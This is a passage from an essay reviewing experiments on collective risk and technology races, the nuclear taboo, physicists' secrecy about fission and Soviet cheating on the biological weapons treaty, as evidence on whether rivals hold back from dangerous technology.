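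By the same formula, a larger loss from the disaster raises the expected loss from each missing chip, so cooperation can survive more uncertainty. With thresholds between 100 and 200, paying would be an equilibrium if the disaster cost each student at least €95, though Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses that large. Rivals who believe a technology could kill them might therefore stop well short of the danger without knowing exactly where it begins. But the prize in a race may be enormous too, and restraint depends on how the disaster compares with the gain from taking one more step.

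In a technology race, the threshold might be the level of capability at which people lose control of a system. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can match each other's progress at the limit of what is safe because both know where that limit is. But two real laboratories may each think that their next model is very unlikely to cross the threshold. Each would then gain the whole advantage of building it while sharing the small increase in risk with everyone else.

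### Warnings along the way

Rivals may learn more about the danger as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether an early warning would help. They gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six. Players who failed to prevent the disaster lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Unlike Milinski and colleagues' students, they could make pledges at the start and again halfway through.

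When the players knew that the fund needed $120, nine of the ten groups succeeded. In the other three versions, players at first knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Groups that got no warning had an average 42 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The average was 61 percent when a surprise message halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement could be random variation. A vaguer warning, which narrowed the range to $84–156, didn't help.

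Uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, partly because the target could be very low. A group that paid $101 was safe 42 percent of the time. The players also paid more consistently. Uncertainty cut their average contributions by about 15 percent, whereas it cut the number of chips Barrett and Dannenberg's students bought by about half. Playing several rounds and being able to see what the others had done may have helped.

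Even among the ten groups that received the precise warning, only two paid enough to cover every possible target, which would have taken an equal share of $22 each. On average the groups paid slightly more than $120, the middle of the range, and still faced a 39 percent chance of disaster. This is a bad sign for a race toward a danger that nobody would survive, because people who disagree about where the danger begins may settle on the average estimate when they need a wide margin for error.

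### Thirty days with a norm

Players may put money into a fund because they fear the loss or because they think they ought to. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, tried to measure the second motive. In their experiment, 286 people in Spain played one online round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each player started the day with 100 points. If the group paid in fewer than 300 points, its members risked losing what they had left. The chance of loss was 90 percent for half of the experiment and 60 percent for the other half, and the order varied between players.

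Every day, the players guessed how much the others would pay and how much the others thought people ought to pay, the two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Szekely and colleagues counted a norm as strong if the guesses agreed with one another, were accurate and pointed to a narrow range of amounts. On their scale, the norms scored 0.80 when the risk was high and 0.72 when it was low, while random answers would have scored 0.42. Groups reached the target 75 percent of the time at high risk and 48 percent at low risk.

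These scores alone don't prove that danger gave people a stronger sense of duty. A greater risk could simply have made everyone's behavior easier to predict, which would also raise the score. A better test came on eight of the days, when the players said how much they would pay in four situations, knowing that the one matching their group would affect their earnings:

| What most of the others do | Most others think people should pay less than 50 | Most others think people should pay at least 50 |
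|---|---|---|
| Pay less than 50 | 34 points | 49 points |
| Pay at least 50 | 44 points | 52 points |

Other people's opinions made more difference than their behavior, although the opinions had no effect on whether the group reached its target. On the last day, players could also punish one another, and they punished people who had paid less than 50 points much more heavily than those who had paid their share. No rounds were left, so they can't have been trying to make others treat them better later. This is strong evidence that norms, as well as fear, influenced the players.

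The norms didn't clearly outlast the danger. When the risk fell from 90 to 60 percent, people initially contributed 49 points on average, about 2.6 more than people who had only ever faced the lower risk. Their contributions then fell by a third of a point a day, fast enough to erase the difference in about eight days. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the results were similar, but contributions dropped immediately, to 45 points. A norm that depends on a vivid danger may therefore weaken after a few quiet years, even if the danger returns later.

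The main weakness of both studies is that the players were anonymous and changed groups every day, so nobody could build a reputation or lose a partner. Rival scientists and executives know one another, so disapproval might affect them more, but so might loyalty to their own side.

### A race with a private danger

None of these games gave a prize to whoever finished first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but a player's risky choices endangered only that player. They paired people online as rival companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could move forward 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice also earned slightly more money. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units,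 worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the money from the race. If every choice had been unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. If only half had been unsafe, the chance was half as large. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

Before starting, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but people did not. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. People made unsafe choices somewhat more often in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later.

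The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. The table gives the average winnings, in units, from a race of nine rounds, which is the average length under the rules:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | A single unsafe step against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
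| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

A player could beat a careful rival by taking a single unsafe step, which carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the most dangerous version. A higher maximum risk made an all-out race much worse for both players but hardly reduced the temptation to get slightly ahead.

The clearest pattern in the choices was that a player's odds of choosing unsafely were roughly twice as high after a rival had done so. This may have been retaliation, imitation or fear of being overtaken. Fernández Domingos and Han don't claim that one choice caused the next, because they found the pattern by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they hadn't assigned the rivals' choices at random.

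The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafely next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafely themselves, by contrast, those further ahead were more likely to do so again. Losing players also had very little money to protect, since most of the possible winnings came from the prize, so some may have taken risks because they had little to lose rather than because they were afraid of losing.

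### Fear of disaster and fear of a rival

People facing a shared disaster held back most when they knew the threshold and had good reason to expect others to stop before it. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, students knew the threshold and faced a 90 percent risk, but half of the groups failed. In a similar game run by Hurlstone and colleagues, players could make pledges, and nine out of ten groups succeeded. The experiments took place in different countries, so pledges may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is consistent with what Ostrom and others found about communication.

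The race experiment suggests that rivalry can override fear, since people made unsafe choices more than half the time even when always choosing the unsafe option would probably have made them lose everything. However, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, and a private danger may restrain people less than a shared one. Players had no reason to feel guilty toward their rivals or to seek an agreement to protect themselves from their rivals' mistakes.

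The fund games probably make restraint look easier than it would be in a race, because one player can pay more when another pays too little. About a quarter of Szekely and colleagues' players tended to do this, giving more when they expected others to give less. In a race where any competitor can cause the disaster, a careful laboratory can't make up for a reckless one by being more careful. Even in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, two groups failed when the threshold and the loss were known, each because one student paid far less than promised.

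### From students to governments

These players risked small sums. The people in Spain earned about €20 for a month of short daily tasks, and the online racers earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 so that nobody would leave with less money than they brought. People might be more careful if they could lose their savings or their lives, but they might also take more risks for a prize worth billions. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

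Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful than success rates. An uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to hold back for governments as well as students, and the effect has appeared in experiments in both Germany and Australia. A company with analysts may notice even sooner that one more step adds little risk. The findings about norms are harder to apply, because executives answer to investors and officials answer to voters, who may punish them for following their consciences.

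Some researchers have tried to make the games more realistic. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was a major challenge in simulated AI races, and that companies raced each other especially when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. These games included more of the politics, but they are weaker evidence about causes than a controlled comparison.

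A closer test would combine a large prize for finishing first with a disaster that ruins both players. Each player would need savings at stake from the start, because the loser in Fernández Domingos and Han's game has so little to lose that extending the setback to both players would not be enough. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, those savings would have to be worth about four times the prize to make a single unsafe step against a careful rival unprofitable.

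The experimenters could then vary whether the players knew where the danger began, could make promises and could see each other's progress. They would also need to choose at random who started behind. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether falling behind makes people reckless or whether reckless and careful people end up in different positions. Running the same game with executives, military officers and officials would help show how well students' behavior predicts theirs.

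## Whether nuclear restraint rests on norms or on deterrence

The experiments on shared catastrophe put only small sums at risk. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments made the decisions and millions of lives depended on them. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. None has gone off in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Some scholars attribute much of this restraint to a taboo against using nuclear weapons, while others attribute it to deterrence, the fear of retaliation. If deterrence explains all of it, then it is not evidence that norms can restrain a race.

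### Opponents who could not strike back

Fear of retaliation explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't use nuclear weapons on each other after the late 1950s, when both countries were vulnerable. It explains less well why they didn't use them in wars against countries without the bomb. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, all without using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons is a necessary part of the explanation, but not all of it.

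A state may have practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons even when the enemy can't retaliate. A strike might bring the enemy's stronger ally into the war, use up scarce bombs or fail to destroy anything important. If such reasons were enough to explain restraint, Tannenwald would expect the records of private meetings to contain little else. If a taboo mattered, some officials should have called nuclear use wrong in itself, or treated other people's horror of it as an obstacle.

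Records of the Korean War show both practical and moral objections to using the bomb. In 1950 President Truman's top military advisers thought the United States had too few bombs to spare any from the defense of Europe, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. A State Department official warned that atomic bombing would damage world opinion far more than conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical. The practical objections may have depended partly on the moral ones. Officers tended to find good targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. Few thought that good targets existed but should be left alone.

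The best evidence for the taboo comes from President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who both wanted to get rid of it. Eisenhower saw atomic weapons as a quick and fairly cheap way to end the Korean War. In March 1953, soon after taking office, he agreed with Dulles that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed." Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being. They were talking privately to their advisers, so they had little reason to pretend that they felt constrained.

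The Korean War is weaker evidence that the nuclear taboo kept the bomb from being used. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have gone ahead. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision to use the bomb.

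During the Vietnam War, the United States had plenty of nuclear weapons and suitable targets for them, but did not use them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation mattered very little. Officials did worry about a wider war with China. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he also thought using nuclear weapons was morally unacceptable, and that he privately advised both presidents never to use them first.

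McNamara said this years later, when it reflected well on him, so a meeting in 1965 is better evidence. The weapons physicist Samuel Cohen told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to fire metal projectiles at the enemy. The effects on the target would be purely conventional, and in one version the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. By Cohen's account, the planners still opposed the idea unanimously. They can't have been objecting to nuclear damage on the battlefield, though they may have feared where the idea would lead.

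Richard Nixon apparently had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his advisers planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes, and Nixon canceled it after huge antiwar protests. The protesters opposed the whole war, so the cancellation is poor evidence of a specifically nuclear taboo. But Nixon wrote that using nuclear weapons would have caused an uproar that damaged American foreign policy everywhere. A norm can therefore restrain a leader who doesn't share it, if enough other people do.

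### What a civilized country does not do

Norms can limit what people do and also shape how they classify things and see themselves. The nuclear taboo does both, according to Tannenwald. It limits the first use of nuclear weapons and helps define them as barbaric and a civilized country as one that wouldn't use them. Eisenhower treated the taboo as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of using nuclear weapons. By the 1991 war with Iraq, American leaders hardly considered using them, although the United States and its allies had nearly a thousand on ships in the Persian Gulf. President George H. W. Bush had decided not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

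A realist would reply that the United States could win that war without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees, but asks why they had become a last resort, and suggests that the taboo was one reason the country had developed good conventional alternatives. This may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if it can use the taboo to explain both why nobody used nuclear weapons and why nobody needed them. Realism can have the same problem.

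A taboo on one weapon can also make others look more acceptable. Truman refused to use a nuclear weapon against a dam on the Yalu River, but American aircraft later bombed the river's hydroelectric plants with conventional weapons. In Vietnam the United States dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

The origins of the taboo are a problem for Mearsheimer's view that the most powerful states write the rules. From 1953, Eisenhower's government tried to persuade the world that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. As Tannenwald (2005) recounts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, protesters, scientists and countries without the bomb campaigned against this view, and by the end of the decade Eisenhower and Dulles conceded that they hadn't changed people's minds. Power politics helped to create the taboo, since the Soviet Union had its own reasons to stigmatize a weapon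 in which its rival was ahead, but the taboo still grew against the wishes of the strongest nuclear power.

### A line between none and some

Schelling explained nuclear restraint as a convention that countries kept without signing anything. The limit that stands out is "none," as with poison gas. The convention covers even nuclear weapons that are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, because once an army has used any nuclear weapon, there is no obvious place to stop.

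On this account, the convention grows more valuable as it ages. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack, and Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear powers had something to lose by breaking the tradition. People defended the convention even when breaking it would have hurt nobody. In the 1970s, for example, American arms controllers and energy experts dismissed a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. The Soviet Union denied during the 1960s that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs and would have been useless in a nuclear war.

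Prudence alone could sustain this convention. Suppose a nuclear strike on a defenseless enemy would save 20,000 of the attacker's soldiers but make other countries readier to use nuclear weapons later, and that a later strike would kill a million of the attacker's citizens. A government that cares only about its own people should then hold back if its strike would raise the chance of the later one by more than 2 percentage points, even if it has no moral objection and does not fear its present enemy. Tannenwald finds little sign that American leaders reasoned this way during the Korean War, but the spread of nuclear weapons had become a more prominent concern by the early 1960s.

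### What Americans say they would approve

If people hold a strong taboo against nuclear weapons, they should reject them even when they work better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this on the American public in *Atomic Aversion*. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, they used five nationally representative groups of about 150 people. In one experiment, participants read an invented news story about terrorists with a base in Syria and a few stolen Russian nuclear weapons. One group read that a nuclear attack and a conventional attack on the base each had a 90 percent chance of success. Other groups read that the nuclear attack was more likely to succeed.

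People were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had the advantage. Press said that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale." Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly for fear that other countries would follow the example. This fits Schelling's convention better than it fits a taboo.

Polls about Hiroshima had suggested otherwise. American approval of the bombing fell from about 85 percent in 1945 to less than half in 2015. But those polls didn't make people choose between dropping a bomb and losing soldiers in an invasion. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, did. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which continued ground fighting would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city. The table combines figures from The Journalist's Resource, which says the sample was 780 adults,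 and The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*:

| Proposed strike | Share who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 48% |

The first two strikes differ only in the weapon, so the drop of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support by only 8 more points, and in a sample this small that difference could be due to chance. About 59 percent approved of the strike that killed 2 million, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, so even some people who preferred the ground war would have accepted the bombing. When another version added the option of a diplomatic settlement, 41 percent chose it and 40 percent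 still preferred a nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

These experiments are strong evidence that most Americans don't find nuclear use unthinkable when they answer a survey. They are weaker evidence of how Americans would react in a real crisis, when generals, allies and foreign-policy experts would probably object in public. Leaders also respond to the disapproval they expect, so a president who wrongly believes that voters hold a taboo will be just as careful as one who is right, at least until polling shows the belief is wrong.

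Sagan and Valentino's 2025 article added some of that public argument to the experiment by having participants read arguments both for and against using nuclear weapons. Most of the messages had little effect once people had seen the counterarguments, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford research center that Sagan helps to direct. The exception was a warning that American use could encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Most people in these studies therefore seem closer to the prudent government in the example above than to someone with a taboo.

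Studies by other researchers give norms more weight. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review by Goddard and Larkin (2025), reports that the American results also held in Britain, France and Israel, but that Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found a significant effect of ethical and legal norms when they repeated the Iran experiment with some changes. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found in 2023 that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. This is some of the best survey evidence for a taboo, because such an explosion would kill few people or none, although respondents may also have feared it would lead to a wider war.

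### More than two explanations

Goddard and Larkin argue that the distinction between norms and reason is too coarse. A rational leader may hold back because retaliation would be ruinous or because an enemy's threat to retaliate is believable, while a moral leader may object to any nuclear explosion or only to killing civilians. Leaders and campaigners also argue about which norm applies, so its meaning can change.

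These explanations often lead to the same behavior, but new weapons could separate them. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force as low as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and may land within five meters of its target. By one estimate, an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older weapons but perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones. Goddard and Larkin work out what each explanation predicts as such weapons spread:

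| Reason for restraint | Effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would be ruinous | Use becomes more likely, because both sides expect less damage |
| Threats to retaliate are believable | Use becomes less likely, because a small response is easier to believe |
| Any nuclear explosion is taboo | Little change |
| Killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
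| People argue over which norm applies | The effect depends on who wins the argument |

Campaigners may accidentally weaken the taboo if they condemn nuclear weapons mainly as indiscriminate, because a government can answer that its new ones are not.

### A president's horror

Dread can restrain a leader without a norm or any fear of retaliation. On August 10, 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman saw reports and photographs of what the bomb had done and ordered a halt to atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible," according to Tannenwald's 2005 article. Japan could not retaliate in kind, and there was no taboo yet, since most Americans approved of the bombings.

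Japan offered to surrender that same day, provided the emperor kept his position, so Truman also had a practical reason to wait. But his later conduct suggests the horror was real. He put the bombs in civilian custody and allowed only the president to order their use. He later recalled that during the Korean War he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

A president's dread of nuclear weapons depends heavily on who is in office. Eisenhower felt much less of it than Truman and wanted to use atomic weapons in Korea. Truman's dread also had limits. In April 1951 the American commander in Korea received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea. Truman's custody rules may have mattered more in the long run than his feelings, since they kept the bomb separate from ordinary weapons after he left office.

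### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Suppose a leader could save many soldiers by using a nuclear weapon against an enemy with no nuclear ally, and was certain that nobody would ever find out. The leader would no longer have to fear retaliation, disapproval or setting a precedent. A leader who still refused would have to be acting on conviction or dread. Nuclear explosions are hard to hide, so a real leader is unlikely to face exactly this choice, but researchers could put it to officials in a war game.

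They could then change one condition at a time. If officials refused only when other governments would learn of the strike, they would probably be worried about precedent or retaliation. If they refused only when their own voters would learn of it, they would probably be worried about disapproval at home. Changing the number of civilian deaths would help distinguish a taboo on nuclear weapons from a rule against killing civilians. Goddard and Larkin also recommend studying officials through war games, because they doubt that the public is a good guide to what leaders would do. Records of war games from 1958 to 1972 suggest that officials worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers.

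Private records from more countries would also help, because most of the evidence for the taboo is American. Soviet papers on Afghanistan or British papers on the Falklands War might show whether leaders there rejected nuclear weapons as wrong, rejected them as useless or never discussed them. If they never discussed them, the reason would be hard to determine, because leaders could leave out an option they found unthinkable or one they merely found pointless.

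### Restraint in use, but not in building

Whatever prevented the use of nuclear weapons did little to stop governments from building them. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while the taboo was emerging. In the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to Tannenwald's later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*. Dulles complained in 1953 that the United States was spending vast sums on weapons it couldn't use, but he wanted to weaken the taboo rather than stop building them.

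Countries have shown some restraint in acquiring and testing nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland once expected to acquire them but never did, and most countries later promised not to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about a test ban in 1963, but it covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground. In 2017, 122 countries supported a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed countries has joined it, and nearly all are modernizing their arsenals.

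A nuclear attack is a single act that the whole world would notice, but adding one more warhead to thousands crosses no equally clear line. Governments could also accept the taboo on using nuclear weapons and keep competing, because they could justify each new weapon as a deterrent. A norm against use would come too late for a technology that could cause a disaster during development or testing.

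## Whether restraint survives the suspicion that a rival is cheating

Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a few physicists tried to stop the knowledge of how to build one from spreading. They didn't know what German scientists were doing and weren't sure how far they could trust their colleagues abroad. Governments that later renounced biological and chemical weapons had similar doubts about one another, and in some cases the doubts were justified.

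### Physicists who tried to keep a secret

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in England, proposed that physicists share dangerous results about nuclear chain reactions only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought such reactions unworkable. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how this changed in January 1939, when news of uranium fission reached New York. If each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps explode. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement of those neutrons from the Nazis.

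Enrico Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy with his Jewish wife, also had reason to fear a German bomb. But he thought one unlikely and considered open publication basic to scientific morality. In March, days after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller argued with him at length. Out of loyalty to his colleagues, Fermi said he would go along with the majority despite his principle, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Other American physicists promised to withhold results too, and two prominent British physicists backed the plan.

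Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His group also wanted credit for its discoveries, which would help it raise money for research on nuclear power. And it found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact when the only people promoting it seemed to be two refugees. Fermi had written to Joliot in February about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. Then an American news release made it look to the French as if the secret was already out, by wrongly reporting that a Washington laboratory had already made the discovery they had just published. The Washington group had in fact made a different, harmless discovery and was willing to keep quiet.

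A false suspicion helped end the first attempt at restraint. In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Americans published too.

Szilard and others kept trying, and by the spring of 1940 they were having some success. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he kept it secret when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked. The measurement mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon wouldn't work, and tried to use deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

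In June two physicists at Berkeley published a finding that was a step toward plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee withheld the sensitive papers from publication and showed them only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so their authors would lose little credit. Within weeks the censorship was total, with no government involvement. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

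Breit's plan required less trust than Szilard's. A few editors could stop anyone from publishing, so a physicist no longer had to guess what a dozen laboratories would do. The physicists were also now keeping a secret for one side in a war, and had stopped trying to include everyone who shared the danger.

Their silence did not stop the race and may have brought in another competitor. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. One of them, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin in 1942, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Secrecy on both sides also hid how little progress Germany was making, so fear of a German bomb lasted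 until late in the war.

### Why Rotblat left almost alone

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when that fear lifted. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear Germany would fail. Rotblat had already begun to doubt the project's purpose. In March 1944 he heard its military head, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies losing thousands of soldiers a day.

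*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat's colleagues had for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years, and his colleagues might have described themselves more kindly.

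When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, his colleagues had little chance to follow his example, because security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons. His cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Any physicists who would have left once a few others had could not tell that he was the first. Loyalty to the Allies had persuaded physicists to withhold their papers, but it gave them no reason to stop working on the bomb.

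### A renunciation without a bargain

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons and limited American research to defense, without asking for anything in return. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that the weapons' consequences were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. He also recalled that officials in Eisenhower's time had treated the subject as taboo. That revulsion had done nothing to end the program and may have protected it from scrutiny.

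In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents), Nixon wrote that the decision would not leave the United States vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored these restraints. According to a later account by his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had argued that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal but might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. A superpower therefore had good reason to discredit them.

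The stag hunt from the opening section shows why suspicion mattered so little. Joint restraint brings each side 3, racing alone brings 2 and joint racing brings 1. Let *x* be the payoff to a side that holds back while its rival cheats. Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of cheating is no more than

1/(2 − *x*).

In the original game *x* is 0, which gives the same 50 percent limit as before. But if a rival's cheating does the victim no more harm than open competition would, *x* is 1, and the victim does at least as well by holding back even if it is certain the rival is cheating. For a country with thousands of nuclear weapons facing a rival's germ arsenal, *x* may have been close to 1.

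Nixon was less generous about chemical weapons. He promised not to use them first, but kept the stockpile to deter others.

### What the convention left out

In 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to Britain's proposal for a treaty against biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research. The convention also has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Because members may keep small amounts of dangerous germs for defensive work, a country can pass off a weapons laboratory as a vaccine laboratory.

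The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some nominally civilian. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, and its reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

The United States may have encouraged some of this by mistake. American intelligence was using a double agent to mislead Moscow about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement the agent reported that a secret offensive program was continuing. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that the lie may have led to a huge increase in Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress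 that the lie had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both may be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat could still have copied what it thought its rival was making. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention the false reports, but they date only from 1986 onward.

Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, which the United States publicly doubted. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and described the program. American and British leaders raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but negotiations over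 visits to Russian military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and the laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. The U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025) still had separate entries on biological weapons for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

The United States never restarted its offensive program, either when it suspected that the Soviet Union had one or after it had proof. This is the clearest case of restraint surviving a rival's cheating. However, no Soviet delivery system could carry these weapons to any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and Washington had other ways to retaliate. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do if a cheating rival were about to win.

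### Useless, uncontrollable or repugnant

Nixon ended the American biological weapons program just as it had succeeded after 25 years of effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Sceptics can say with some truth that the United States didn't need these weapons, but Soviet planners, who also had nuclear weapons, thought germ weapons worth an enormous investment. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) warns that people tend to misread restraint in hindsight by assuming that a government which gave up a technology must have known it would fail.

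Fear of infecting one's own side is a strong reason not to spread plague near one's own army. In 1942 Japanese forces spread disease in eastern China, and thousands of their own soldiers reportedly fell ill. The fear is a weaker reason not to use anthrax, which both superpowers developed and which hardly ever passes from person to person. If this fear were the main cause of restraint, governments should have been much more willing to use anthrax than plague.

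Revulsion is harder to measure. In the 1920s the Soviet Union said openly that it might use such weapons if others did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that it read the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, as a promise not to use them first, and so felt free to develop them. After 1972 it lied about its weapons, which suggests that possession had become shameful as well as illegal. But because the government could avoid the shame by lying, shame did not make it stop. For most countries, all three reasons favored restraint, and there was little to gain by cheating.

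### Why armies left their gas unused

Chemical weapons had already proved effective in the First World War, when gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million. In the Second World War, all the main powers in Europe had stocks of gas but almost never used it on the battlefield. Hitler's government murdered millions of people in gas chambers, so moral objections to gas can't explain why it didn't use gas on enemy troops.

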